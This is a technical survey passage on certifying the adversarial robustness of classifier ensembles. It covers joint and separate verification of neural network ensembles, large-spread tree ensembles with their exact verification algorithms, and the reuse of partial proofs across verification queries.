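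The paper reports logarithmic scores, which convert to geometric means of the probability assigned to the correct class. For the MNIST ensemble, this mean is about 90% on unaltered images. If each pixel may change by 2/256, the new bounds guarantee a mean of about 78%, compared with about 77% for older linear bounds. At 4/256, the guarantees are about 50% and 48%. The gain is small for the extra time, about 92 seconds per image instead of 11, although Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and warn against drawing strong conclusions from the run times. They also tried a faster, looser version that treats each member separately.

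### A robust average implies robust unanimity

Jonas and Evans prove that if an averaging ensemble is robust at an input, the same members combined by unanimity are robust there too. A joint proof that the averaging ensemble is robust can therefore certify the unanimity ensemble without a second query.

To prove this by contradiction, let t be the correct class, and suppose that the average is robust but unanimity is not. Then at some input x′ in the region, all members choose the same wrong class j, so each member's score for j is at least as high as its score for t. Adding these inequalities over the members shows that the average score for j is at least as high as that for t. This contradicts the robustness of the average, which requires t to have the higher average score at x′.

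The argument works for scores and for softmax probabilities, because it relies only on each member choosing its highest-scoring class. The printed proof's further conclusion, that at least one member must be robust on its own, doesn't follow, because different members may be correct at different inputs. In the example with margins 4|x| − 1 and 3 − 4|x|, the average is robust although neither member is.

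Averaging and separate certification can each prove unanimity where the other fails, although Jonas and Evans also describe the average as the less strict test. If one member's margin is 0.1 everywhere and the other's falls to −1, the first member's certificate is enough for unanimity, but the average fails. An engineer verifying a unanimity ensemble can therefore accept a certificate from either test. The theorem does not extend to majority votes, because one member's large margin can keep the average positive while most members vote for the wrong class.

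### Jonas and Evans's joint experiments

Jonas and Evans tried two joint verifiers on MNIST. They could apply the first, an exact mixed-integer method, only to a pair of very small networks, one with two fully connected layers and the other with three. They trained one network to be robust on even digits and the other on odd digits. Neither became very robust, with robust accuracies of 23% and 28% at ε = 0.02 per pixel.

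For each of 100 test images, they then looked for the smallest change that would cause an error, measured as the sum of the changes to all pixels. More than 90% of the searches finished within the 240-second limit. At every distance they plotted, the average of the two networks had more certified images than either network alone. They did not use the method for the larger ensembles because deeper networks and convolutional layers made it much slower.

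Their second verifier replaces the exact problem with a convex relaxation. It handled networks with two convolutional and three fully connected layers at ε = 0.1 per pixel. To join the members, Jonas and Evans first rewrote the convolutional layers as ordinary weight matrices, which let them use the existing verifier unchanged.

They made the members diverse by training each one to resist different mistakes. The training method uses a ten-by-ten table of zeros and ones, where a one in row i and column j means the network should withstand attempts to make it classify digit i as digit j. Some ensembles divide the rows, so that each member protects certain digits against every wrong answer. The clustered ensembles group digits that are easy to confuse. In the clustered pair, for example, one member protects 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the other protects the remaining digits.

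The single network trained on all ten digits had a certified accuracy of 72.7% and misclassified 5.0% of unaltered images. The table gives the ensembles' results, using separate certificates for the unanimity column and the joint relaxation for the averaging column.

| Ensemble | Unanimity, certified | Average, certified | Average, error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, even and odd digits | 74.7% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
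| Two members, clustered digits | 77.3% | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five members, digits paired by remainder after division by 5 | 84.1% | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Five members, clustered digits | 83.8% | 84.3% | 1.4% |
| Ten members, one digit each | 85.4% | 85.6% | 1.5% |

The best two-member average improves certified accuracy over the single network by 5.4 percentage points, and the ten-member average improves it by 12.9. Unlike unanimity, averaging also never rejects an input. But every member has the same architecture as the single network, so the ten-member ensemble has ten times as many weights. Jonas and Evans did not compare it with a single network of that size, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from combining members and how much from using a larger model.

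Most of the improvement also appears when the members are verified separately. Jointly verifying their average adds between 0.2 and 1.2 points over certifying each member separately and requiring unanimity. An exact joint verifier might add more, since a relaxation can miss cases where the members err at different inputs, but nobody ran one on these ensembles.

The choice of training tables mattered a lot. When Jonas and Evans divided the columns instead of the rows, so that one member resisted changes into even digits and the other resisted changes into odd digits, they could certify only 35.6% of the test images. An image is robust only if it withstands changes into all nine wrong classes, and neither member had been trained to resist all nine for any digit. Jonas and Evans write that their methods "cannot yet scale beyond tiny models".

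### Randomised attacks on an ensemble

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, ask a different question. In their model the ensemble does not combine its members' answers. The attacker first chooses a set of attacks and a probability for each, and the defender then picks the one member that does best against that mixture. The value of a randomised attack is

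the lowest value, over all members c, of the average over all images x of the probability that c misclassifies x under attack.

An ensemble is robust for given ε and α if no randomised attack within distance ε reaches a value of α. Suppose there are two members and one image. Moving the image left fools only the first member, and moving it right fools only the second. Either attack alone has value zero, since the defender can pick the member it doesn't fool. If the attacker chooses left or right with equal probability, each member fails half the time and the value is 0.5. Under Jonas and Evans's definition, the same two members are robust as a unanimity ensemble, because no single input fools both.

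Gross and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack of a given value exists is NP-hard. They start from a problem already known to be hard, deciding whether a network g can produce an output between two limits. They build one classifier that errs exactly when g's output is at or above the lower limit, and another that errs exactly when the output is at or below the upper limit. Similar classifiers represent the limits on the inputs. An attack can fool all these classifiers at once only if some input satisfies all the limits. The result shows that the ensemble problem is at least as hard as the single-network one, but not how much harder each added member makes it.

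The attacker's set of attacks must also be finite for a solver to search for it. If two attacks fool each member on the same number of images, the attacker can drop one and give its probability to the other without changing the value. For four images and three members, this leaves at most 5³ = 125 attacks. A standard result about zero-sum games lowers this limit to the number of members, so the attacker can reach the best possible value with three attacks.

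Gross and colleagues encode the search both as a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problem, which combines logical conditions with arithmetic, and as a MILP. They use Z3 to solve the first and the commercial solver Gurobi to solve the second. The unknowns are the attacks and their probabilities, and the constraints require every member's expected error to reach α. Each attack can change each image differently, so a single problem with three members, two attacks and four images must include 24 network evaluations.

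The experiments use two or three binary classifiers and two to four images of between 6 × 6 and 10 × 10 pixels. In the comparison of the two encodings, Gurobi solved 13 of 14 problems, each within 145 seconds, while Z3 solved only four within two hours and never proved an ensemble robust. Gurobi failed only on a traffic-sign problem with ε = 0.1, which it solved in 17 seconds when ε was reduced to 0.01.

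The verdicts of "robust" are weaker than they sound. Six of the seven in the paper's main tables use α = 1. An attack reaches that value only if it fools every member on every image, so the verdict means that on at least one image no permitted change fools all the members. The seventh uses α = 0.9 with three members and four images, but the solver considered only two attacks. Three attacks could each fail against only one member on one image, with a different member for each attack. An equal mixture of the three would have a value of 11/12, about 0.92, and a search limited to two attacks would not find it.

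The stronger evidence for joint search is that searching for attacks on each member separately made ensembles look safer than they were. In 11 test problems, Gross and colleagues computed the best attack on each member. Choosing among these attacks at random gave a value of 0.33, and the best single one gave between 0.25 and 0.75. The joint search found attacks with a value of 1 in all 11 problems.

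### Soft voting when one member fails

Kovács and colleagues study how one faulty member affects an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities (soft voting). They trained five kinds of network on MNIST and formed 100 five-member ensembles of each kind. They then replaced one member of each ensemble with a network trained without examples of three of the ten digits. Average accuracy fell most for ensembles of linear classifiers, by 0.16 percentage points, from 92.57% to 92.41%. The gap between the two highest average probabilities fell by up to about 12%.

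For the formal verification, Kovács and colleagues used Marabou, a research verifier that does not support the softmax, so they removed the softmax and summed the members' raw scores instead. This rule can disagree with the one used in the accuracy test, as the example with margins of 2, 2 and −5 shows, so a proof about summed scores may not hold for the ensembles in that test.

The experiments include 50 instances for each kind of network and each choice of missing digits. In the main query, Marabou searches for any input that the intact ensemble and the one with the faulty member classify differently. Each query contains six networks, because the two ensembles share four members. The description mentions no restriction to a small region around a test image, so the query is much broader than local robustness. In most cases Marabou found such an input within the 1,200-second limit, and in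 some it proved that none exists. These findings are compatible with the tiny loss of accuracy, since the two ensembles differ if they disagree on even one artificial image anywhere in the input space.

The queries that Marabou solved were small. Those for linear classifiers have no ReLU neurons, and those for networks with one hidden layer have 192 or 384. The queries for convolutional ensembles have 64,896 or 129,792, and Marabou ran out of memory on all of them, on machines with 32 GB. It also reported a few pairs of ensembles as different when their predictions were identical, because the encoding handles very small score differences imprecisely. For most of the ensembles that Marabou could handle, the formal result was a counterexample rather than one of the "provable guarantees of fault tolerance" mentioned in the abstract.

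### The cost of a joint query

The main drawback of the composite network is its size. It has about k times as many neurons as one member, so the verifier may have to search far more combinations of phases. Even with members of just 30 hidden neurons each, 35% of Amir and colleagues' queries on five-member MNIST ensembles were unfinished after 24 hours.

An engineer can reduce the number of joint queries by running the separate queries first and building the composite network only for inputs that those queries leave undecided. This doesn't make the remaining joint queries any easier, and they are likely to be the hard ones.

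Another response is to keep the joint problem but solve it in parts. *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks* (2021) does this for the related task of finding the input that maximises the average output of several networks. It gives each network its own copy of the input and adds constraints that make the copies equal. It then removes those constraints and puts a penalty in the objective instead, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation. For the two-member example at the start of this section, the new problem is to minimise

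(m₁(x₁) + m₂(x₂)) / 2 + λ(x₁ − x₂).

When x₁ = x₂ the penalty is zero, so for any fixed λ the minimum is a valid lower bound on the average margin. The solver can also minimise over x₁ and x₂ separately, without searching both networks at once. Setting λ = 0 averages the separate minima and gives a bound of −1, and no other λ improves on this over the whole region. But once the verifier splits the region and restricts both copies to positive values, λ = −2 gives exactly 1, the true average margin. This example needs only one split, but larger ensembles may need many. For images, λ becomes a list with one number per pixel for each additional member.

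In *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar penalty to separate one network from the rest of a larger optimisation problem. They report that a single "monolithic" encoding of the whole problem quickly becomes intractable, whereas the computation needed for each round of their method grows only linearly with the size of the network. However, they handle the network with first-order optimisation, which follows local slopes towards a better solution. This can find good solutions but does not prove that no better one exists, so it could not provide a certificate by itself.

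Verifiers can also choose splits that suit a joint query. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two runs of the same network on nearby inputs, and split on whether the difference between corresponding neurons is positive or negative. On 817 problems, their method solved more instances, and did so faster, than methods that split on individual neurons, although it is still incomplete. It relies on both runs having the same weights, so that a small difference in one layer leads to a bounded difference in the next. Independently trained ensemble members have different weights, and their corresponding neurons can differ widely even on identical inputs.

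## Building ensembles whose separate proofs add up exactly

A joint query takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to work out which of the members' errors can occur at the same input. An engineer can avoid that work by training the members so that an attack on one never interferes with an attack on another, which lets separate proofs combine without losing precision. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) call this approach "verifiable learning" in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. They developed it for ensembles of decision trees, which are simple enough that one can show exactly when separate proofs suffice.

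### Why one tree is easy and a hundred are hard

A decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold at each internal node. The input goes left if the feature's value is at most the threshold and right otherwise. It eventually reaches a leaf, which holds a class or a numerical score. Suppose a tree first tests whether x₁ ≤ 10 and then, for inputs that pass, whether x₂ ≤ 5. The inputs that pass both tests fill the box x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 5, and all reach the same leaf. Every leaf has such a box, and together the boxes cover the input space without overlapping.

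This makes a single tree easy to verify. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) calculate the smallest change that moves x₀ into each leaf's box. In each coordinate, the change is zero if x₀ lies between the sides of the box, and otherwise the distance to the nearer side. The tree is robust if every leaf with a wrong class is more than ε away. The check takes one pass over the tree, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

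A tree ensemble's output depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* that ten trees with 64 leaves each have about 10¹⁸ combinations of leaves. Many of these are impossible because no input reaches all ten leaves, but ruling them out is hard in general. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that verifying a tree ensemble is NP-complete, and later work extended the result to ensembles in which each tree has only one split.

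Chen and colleagues turn the search for possible combinations into a problem about graphs.

1. They discard every leaf whose box lies wholly outside the region.
2. They draw each remaining leaf as a point, and join two leaves from different trees with a line if their boxes overlap.
3. They look for sets of leaves, one from each tree, in which a line joins every pair. Such a set is called a clique.

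Each clique is a combination that some input in the region reaches, because if every two boxes in a collection overlap, they all share a common point. This property depends on the boxes having sides parallel to the axes, since three thin rectangles at different angles can form a triangle in which every two overlap but no point lies in all three. The ensemble is robust if no clique's scores add up to a wrong answer.

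With K trees, at most n leaves per tree and d features, this search takes time of order nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. Exact verification is therefore feasible for a few trees or a few features, but generally not for a hundred trees that classify images.

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues calculate a bound instead. The crudest version ignores the lines between leaves and adds up the worst score that each tree can reach on its own. This is the simple rule for averaging ensembles applied to trees, and it can be too pessimistic because it includes impossible combinations of leaves. To tighten the bound, they merge the trees in groups of two to four, list the possible combinations within each group, and add up the groups' worst scores. Merging the groups again tightens the bound further, and merging all the trees gives the exact answer but takes an exponential amount of computation.

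They tested this on ordinary boosted tree ensembles for nine datasets. For each input, they computed a lower bound on the smallest change that could cause an error. On average, the bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact value, and computing it was about three to 3,000 times as fast as finding the exact value with MILP. The percentages are approximate because, on the slowest problems, the exact values were averaged over 50 inputs and the bounds over 500.

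### Dividing the input instead of the ensemble

Devos and colleagues keep all the trees together and divide the input space. They translate the ensemble and the engineer's question into a logical formula for an SMT solver, then repeat three steps.

1. Remove every branch that the question makes unreachable. If the question concerns people aged 32 or over, for example, no input goes to the left of a test for "age under 23".
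2. Run the solver with a time limit.
3. If it does not finish, choose one of the trees' thresholds, split the input space there, and return to the first step for each half. The best threshold is the one that makes the most leaves unreachable.

In their small example, the first tree outputs 1 if A₁ < 5 and 2 otherwise. The second outputs 5 if the yes-or-no feature A₂ is false. If A₂ is true, it outputs 3 when A₁ < 3 and 4 otherwise. The two trees have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of leaves. If the inputs are split at A₁ = 5, three combinations are possible when A₁ < 5 and two when A₁ ≥ 5.

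As in branch and bound, the split is sound, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. Different computers can work on the halves at the same time. If the engineer stops early, the solver's negative answers still prove the property in some parts of the input space, and the unsolved parts show which regions are hard to verify.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, also divide the input, but to study fairness. They ask how much of the input space is sensitive, meaning that changing a protected attribute, such as gender, could shift the output by more than a given amount. The trees' thresholds cut the space into finitely many cells, each with a constant output, and their tool, XCount, estimates how many cells are sensitive. In their example, two features with two thresholds each give nine cells. Two of these cells differ only in the protected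 feature and have outputs of −15 and 70, so if the permitted gap is 80, both are sensitive. The other seven are not.

For each pair of settings of the protected feature, XCount removes the branches that those settings make unreachable and represents the difference between the two outputs as a decision diagram, a compact graph for a function of yes-or-no variables. These subproblems are much smaller than the whole, but adding their counts would count some cells more than once, because a cell may be sensitive in several pairs. XCount instead keeps a random sample of sensitive cells, removes repeats as it goes, and uses the sample to estimate the total. This gives a statistical guarantee rather than a certificate. With the settings in the experiments, the estimate is within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

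The experiments used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 instances. The better of two existing counting tools solved 721, and a program that builds one decision diagram for the whole ensemble solved 153. Dividing the problem helped, but XCount still left more than half of the instances unsolved.

### Keeping the thresholds apart

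Calzavara and colleagues remove the source of the difficulty by requiring that whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds for it differ by more than 2ε. They call such an ensemble "large-spread".

Suppose ε = 2 and two trees test x₁, one against a threshold of 12 and the other against 17. No starting value lets the attacker change the results of both tests, because the thresholds are 5 apart, which is more than 2ε = 4. If x₁ = 14, the attacker can move it anywhere from 12 to 16, which can change only the first tree's test. If x₁ = 16, the attacker can move it anywhere from 14 to 18, which can change only the second tree's test.

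Thresholds of 10 and 12 are too close together. If x₁ = 11, the attacker can change the result of one tree's test by lowering x₁ to 10, or the other's by raising it above 12, but can't do both at once. Calzavara and colleagues add a third tree with a threshold of 17, which is out of the attacker's reach, and combine the three by majority vote. This ensemble is robust because at most one tree errs at any input. Verifying the trees separately shows only that two of the three are vulnerable, so it can't certify the vote.

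The condition works because each feature varies over an interval of length 2ε, and in a large-spread ensemble all of a feature's thresholds inside that interval belong to the same tree. So no two trees depend on the same feature within the region. An attacker can find the best attack on each tree separately and then apply them all together, because they change different features. Different trees can still use the same feature in different regions of the input space.

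This gives a fast and exact algorithm for a majority vote among m trees, where m is odd and there are two classes.

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it choose the wrong class. The tree is vulnerable if this change is no larger than ε.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees are vulnerable, certify the ensemble.
3. Otherwise, sort the vulnerable trees by the size of the change and take the (m + 1)/2 with the smallest changes.
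4. Calculate the size of these changes combined. If ε limits each feature separately, this is the largest of them. If ε limits the total change, it is their sum. If ε limits the Euclidean length, it is the square root of the sum of their squares.
5. If the combined size is at most ε, an attack exists. Otherwise, certify the ensemble.

If the trees have N nodes in total, the first step takes O(N) time and sorting takes O(m log m), so the whole procedure takes O(N + m log m) time.

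For example, let ε = 2, and suppose that four of five trees are vulnerable, to changes of 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5. An attacker needs to change three votes. If ε limits the total change, the ensemble is robust because the three smallest changes add up to 2.1, even though four of its five trees are vulnerable. If ε limits the change to each feature separately, the combined size is the largest of the three, 1.0, so the attack succeeds.

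When ε limits each feature separately, the last three steps always find an attack. The ensemble is then robust exactly when a majority of its trees are robust, whereas for ordinary ensembles, certifying a majority of the members is sufficient but not necessary.

### What the condition costs

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees violated the condition because they used the same important features, often with the same thresholds. Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is also NP-hard. Large-spread ensembles therefore move some of the difficulty from verification to training, where an engineer faces it only once and can use shortcuts that sometimes fail.

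Their training algorithm starts with a random tree from an ordinary forest. It then repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts with the chosen trees on the fewest features, and moves the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a fixed number of rounds, it discards the tree. For larger ensembles, it can divide the features into groups and train a smaller ensemble on each, since trees that use different features cannot conflict. Training 101 trees with the largest ε took 137 seconds on MNIST and 1,835 seconds on Webspam, a spam-detection dataset.

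The table compares ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees at the largest ε tested. Each task has two classes, such as the digits 2 and 6 in MNIST. Results are given as ranges where the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Certified accuracy, ordinary | Certified accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
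| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Certified accuracy rises in every row, probably because an attacker finds it harder to fool several trees when their thresholds are far apart. The loss of ordinary accuracy varies much more. The MNIST forest loses nothing, but the error rate on REWEMA rises from 2% to 12%. An ordinary forest of 25 trees has an accuracy of 88% on REWEMA, so the condition cancels the whole benefit of adding 76 more trees. On Webspam, the condition lowers accuracy by nine percentage points, but it raises certified accuracy by one point and makes verification much faster.

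CARVE, the verifier for large-spread forests, checked the entire MNIST test set in 129 seconds with 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA, an established verifier for tree ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest, about 112 times as long, and left 190 inputs undecided, with limits of 60 seconds per input and 64 GB of memory. This comparison is fair for an engineer deciding which kind of forest to deploy, but it does not show how much faster CARVE's algorithm would be on the same model, because the two tools verified different forests.

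### Boosted trees and shared budgets

Many widely used tree ensembles are built by boosting, which trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and adds up the trees' numerical scores instead of taking a vote. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the large-spread condition to these ensembles.

If ε limits each feature separately, verification becomes even simpler. The verifier finds the worst leaf the attacker can reach in each tree and adds up the scores. This sum is exact for a large-spread ensemble, because every combination of reachable leaves is possible. For an ordinary ensemble, it is only a bound, the crudest of those Chen and colleagues use. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

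Other limits on the attack are harder to handle, because the attacker has one budget to divide among the trees. In one example, the attacker can raise a tree's score by 0.1 with a change of 1 to one feature, or by 0.6 with a change of 5 to another. The better choice depends on what the attacker could do to the other trees with the remaining budget. This problem doesn't arise for a majority vote, where every changed vote counts equally and the attacker should start with the votes that take the smallest changes to flip.

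Calzavara and colleagues prove that the boosted problem remains NP-hard when the budget limits the total change, the Euclidean length of the change, or the number of features changed. For the total change, their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target G. For each number s, they build a tree that splits once, on its own feature. The tree outputs s if that feature exceeds s, and zero otherwise. Every feature starts slightly above zero, the attacker has a budget of G, and the ensemble errs if the scores total at least G.

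In an example with the numbers 3, 5 and 6, every feature starts at 0.25. If G = 8, the attacker can raise the first two features past 3 and 5 with a total change of about 7.5, and the resulting score of 8 causes an error. If G = 10, changing the outputs of the trees for 3 and 6 gives a score of only 9, while changing those for 5 and 6 requires a total change of about 10.5, which exceeds the budget. No subset adds up to 10, so the ensemble is robust. Each tree is trivial and no two share a feature, so the difficulty comes entirely from the shared budget.

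In practice, a standard method for such budget problems often works well. For each possible whole-number budget, the verifier builds a table of the largest change in score that the attacker can achieve with the first tree, the first two trees and so on. This is fast if the budget is a small number of features. If the budget is a distance, the verifier must first scale the distances and round them to whole numbers. Rounding the distances down and the budget up can produce false alarms, but it cannot make the verifier miss an attack.

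The accuracy results are better for boosted ensembles than for random forests. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, the large-spread boosted ensembles matched the accuracy of ordinary ones in all nine settings where ε limits each feature separately. In the other settings they lost at most three percentage points. On Webspam, however, that loss raised the error rate from 1% to 4%.

Calzavara and colleagues also timed verification of 500 test inputs, using ordinary and large-spread ensembles of the same size. With the largest limit on each feature, the time fell from 3,448 seconds to 4 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2,142 to 4 on Webspam. On MNIST, both verifiers took 3 seconds.

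### The same idea for neural networks

The tree result relies on two conditions that can also be stated for neural networks. Within the region, no two members depend on the same feature, and changing one feature does not reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

Suppose an ensemble has k networks, and each coordinate of the input goes to only one of them. Let gᵢ be network i's margin over a particular rival class, let αᵢ ≥ 0 be its weight, and let the region be a box, so that each coordinate has its own range regardless of the others. Then

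min (α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ) = α₁ min g₁ + … + αₖ min gₖ.

As with any averaging ensemble, the left side can't be smaller than the right. The two are equal here because the networks read different coordinates. For each network, some values of the coordinates it reads minimize its margin, and an attacker can combine these values into one input. Because the region is a box, that input lies inside it, and every margin reaches its minimum there.

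The usual region for local robustness is a box, and it is still a box when pixel values are limited to the range from black to white. An engineer can therefore get an exact answer for the ensemble by verifying each network separately and adding the weighted minima for each rival class. If the verifier is incomplete, the only error is the weighted sum of the errors in the individual bounds.

This design makes the separate proofs exact, but it doesn't make the ensemble robust. The two earlier members, with margins 4|x| − 1 and 3 − 4|x|, have an average margin of 1 at every x. If the second member reads a separate input y, the average becomes 1 + 2|x| − 2|y|, which falls to −1 at x = 0, y = 1. Averaging the separate minima now gives the ensemble's true minimum, but only because that minimum has become negative. Members with disjoint inputs can't compensate for each other's errors the way members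 with a shared input can when they err at different values of it.

When networks share a perturbation budget, the average of their separate minimum margins can differ from the ensemble's minimum margin, as it can for boosted trees. Suppose two networks have margins 1 − 2|δ₁| and 1 − 2|δ₂|, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to their separate inputs, and |δ₁| + |δ₂| is at most 0.8. Each margin can fall to −0.6 if the attacker uses the whole budget on that network, so the separate minima average −0.6. But the attacker can't use the whole budget on both networks at once. The ensemble's average margin is 1 − |δ₁| − |δ₂|, which never falls below 0.2, so the ensemble is robust.

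Separate queries can still give a useful bound in this case if the engineer runs more of them. The verifier finds each network's lowest margin at several budgets, and the engineer then uses a table like the one for boosted trees to find the attacker's best way to divide the total. With five networks and 20 budgets, this takes 100 queries instead of five. To keep the result sound, the engineer must round each network's share up to the next budget tested and allow the rounded shares to add up to slightly more than the real total.

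The design also suits networks less well than trees, for two reasons. First, verifying one tree takes linear time, but verifying one ReLU network is NP-complete, so disjoint inputs remove only the difficulty of combining the members. Second, the large-spread condition lets trees share features because a tree's output doesn't change until a feature crosses a threshold. A network usually responds to small changes in every pixel it reads, so two networks could still depend on the same pixel even if the points at which their neurons change phase were spaced out. The engineer therefore generally has to separate their inputs completely.

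This restricts what an averaging ensemble can learn. Suppose two pixels, each 0 or 1, go to different networks, and the correct class is A when the pixels are equal and B when they differ. Let g₁ and g₂ be the networks' margins for A over B. To classify every case correctly, g₁(0) + g₂(0) and g₁(1) + g₂(1) must be positive, and g₁(0) + g₂(1) and g₁(1) + g₂(0) must be negative. But the first two sums have the same total as the last two, so no pair of networks, however large, can meet all four requirements.

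The tree experiments offer some evidence of how the large-spread condition affects accuracy on real data. When the attacker may change a few features by any amount, no gap between thresholds is wide enough, so the condition requires the trees to use entirely different features. Boosted ensembles trained under this rule matched the 99% accuracy of ordinary ones on MNIST, but reached 96% instead of 97% on Fashion-MNIST and 96% instead of 99% on Webspam. For random forests, dividing the features into groups was optional, and Calzavara and colleagues found that leaving them undivided gave the best results in 18 of 24 settings. They suggest that a tree with access to only some of the features may miss patterns in the data.

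These are all two-class tasks, and most are fairly easy. A network that distinguishes many kinds of object would probably lose more, because that task often requires relating distant parts of an image. The loss would also depend on how the engineer divides the pixels. Four networks that each receive every second pixel in both directions would all have a coarse version of the whole image, which they would lack if each received one contiguous quarter.

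Both papers on large-spread ensembles leave neural networks to future work. Jonas and Evans, Amir and colleagues, and Kovács and colleagues verified neural ensembles in which every member receives the full image. Mohgaonkar and colleagues divide the training examples among their members, but not the pixels. None of these experiments measures how much accuracy a neural ensemble would keep if its members read disjoint parts of the input.

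## Reusing partial results between queries about the same network

Engineers usually put many queries to the same network. To find the largest ε at which a network is robust around an image, an engineer tries a series of values. To show that no 2 × 2 patch of altered pixels can change the answer for a 28 × 28 MNIST image, the engineer needs a proof for each of the patch's 729 possible positions. For an ensemble, the engineer repeats these queries for every member. Most verifiers discard their calculations when a query ends, then repeat much of them for the next one.

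A verifier can avoid some of this repetition by storing a proof about the network's later layers, by proving a property for several similar regions at once, or by recording which combinations of ReLU phases it has already ruled out. The experiments on all three methods use single networks, but an engineer could apply them to each member of an ensemble or to a composite network.

### Templates at an inner layer

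*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that each layer of a network depends only on the layer before it. Suppose a verifier has proved that every combination of values in some box at layer k leads to the correct class, and has stored that box, called a template. If the inputs in a later query can produce only values inside the template at layer k, the network must give them the correct class too, so the verifier can stop at that layer and issue a certificate.

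For example, let a and b be the values of two neurons at layer k, and let the remaining layers compute the margin 5 − a − b. If a and b both lie between 0 and 2, the margin is at least 1, so this box can serve as a template. A new query with a in [0.5, 1.5] and b in [0, 1.8] falls inside the box and needs no more work. If b could reach 2.3, the query would not match the template, and the verifier would have to analyze the remaining layers to establish that the margin is still at least 1.2.

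For queries about altered patches of an image, the procedure has four steps.

1. Use binary search to find the largest ε for which a fast, incomplete verifier can prove robustness around the image.
2. Propagate that region to layer k and enclose the result in a box, with one range per neuron.
3. Rescale the box to the largest size for which the verifier can still prove the correct class, and store it. The original box may be too large, because it can include combinations of values that the region never produces.
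4. For each new query, compute bounds up to layer k. If every neuron's range lies inside the template's range, issue a certificate. Otherwise continue through the remaining layers as usual.

The template is a box so that the comparison is quick. DeepZ, the verifier in these experiments, uses zonotopes, which are shapes with slanted sides that record how neurons vary together. Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another generally takes too long in a large layer, but checking whether a zonotope lies inside a box takes only two comparisons per neuron.

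The method is sound if the verifier has soundly proved the property for the whole template, and if the bounds on the new query contain every value it can produce at layer k. A badly chosen template wastes time but can't cause a false certificate, and the ordinary verifier still checks any query that doesn't match.

Templates are useful mainly because they can also cover regions that lie outside the original one. A patch can turn a black pixel white, which is far outside a region with ε = 0.1. But on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, Fischer and colleagues found that 61% of 2 × 2 patches fell inside the range of the ε = 0.1 region at the first layer, and 83% did at the fifth. They suggest two reasons. Networks gradually discard details that don't affect the class, so the effects of different changes to one image become more similar. The verifier's bounds also become looser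 from layer to layer, which makes it more likely that one set contains another. If the second reason is important, some of the matches result from the verifier's imprecision.

A template at an early layer saves more work per match, but fewer queries match it. On a seven-layer MNIST network, a template at the first layer sped up the patch proofs by a factor of only 1.08, compared with 1.83 at the second layer, 1.72 at the third and 1.49 at the fourth. With templates at both the second and third layers, 94.1% of patches matched, and the time per image fell from 2.14 seconds without templates to 1.11 seconds. Using four templates for different quarters of the image raised the match rate to 95.0%, but building and checking them took so long that the time per image rose to 3.49 seconds.

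On CIFAR-10, only 33.7% of patches matched a template, but the verifier could prove only 42.2% of patches at all, so the templates covered about four-fifths of those it could prove. Across both datasets and two network sizes, templates sped up verification of 2 × 2 patches by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.

The largest gains were for small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness, which a verifier handles by dividing the range of changes into many small pieces. With the coarsest division, one template reduced the time from 3.06 seconds to 1.87, a speed-up of 1.6 times. With the finest, it reduced the time from 38.50 seconds to 13.38, a speed-up of 2.9 times, partly because the time spent building the template was spread over more queries.

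Templates helped much less when the queries concerned different images. Fischer and colleagues built up to 25 templates per digit and layer from MNIST training images, then used them on the whole test set. At best, the time fell from 292 seconds to 241, a speed-up of 1.21, excluding the time to build the templates. About 61% of the test regions matched a template in that run, but about half of these did so only at the fourth of five layers, when little work remained.

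### Proving a group of regions together

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, also look for similarities between images, but they know in advance which images to verify. Their verifier, BaVerLy, groups a few similar images of the same class and tries to prove them all robust with one joint query.

1. BaVerLy runs every image through the network once and records which ReLU neurons are active. It groups images for which few neurons differ.
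2. For each image in a group, it computes separate bounds on the region around that image, up to an inner layer.
3. From that layer on, it searches for a set of values that lies within the bounds of any one of the images and leads to a wrong class.
4. If no such values exist, every region in the group is robust.
5. If the search finds some, BaVerLy identifies the image they belong to, removes it from the group and verifies it separately. It then continues the search for the remaining images.

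The grouping rule is meant to limit the number of unstable neurons. If a neuron is active for one image and inactive for another, it will be unstable in any query that covers both. A badly chosen group can therefore take longer to verify than its members would individually.

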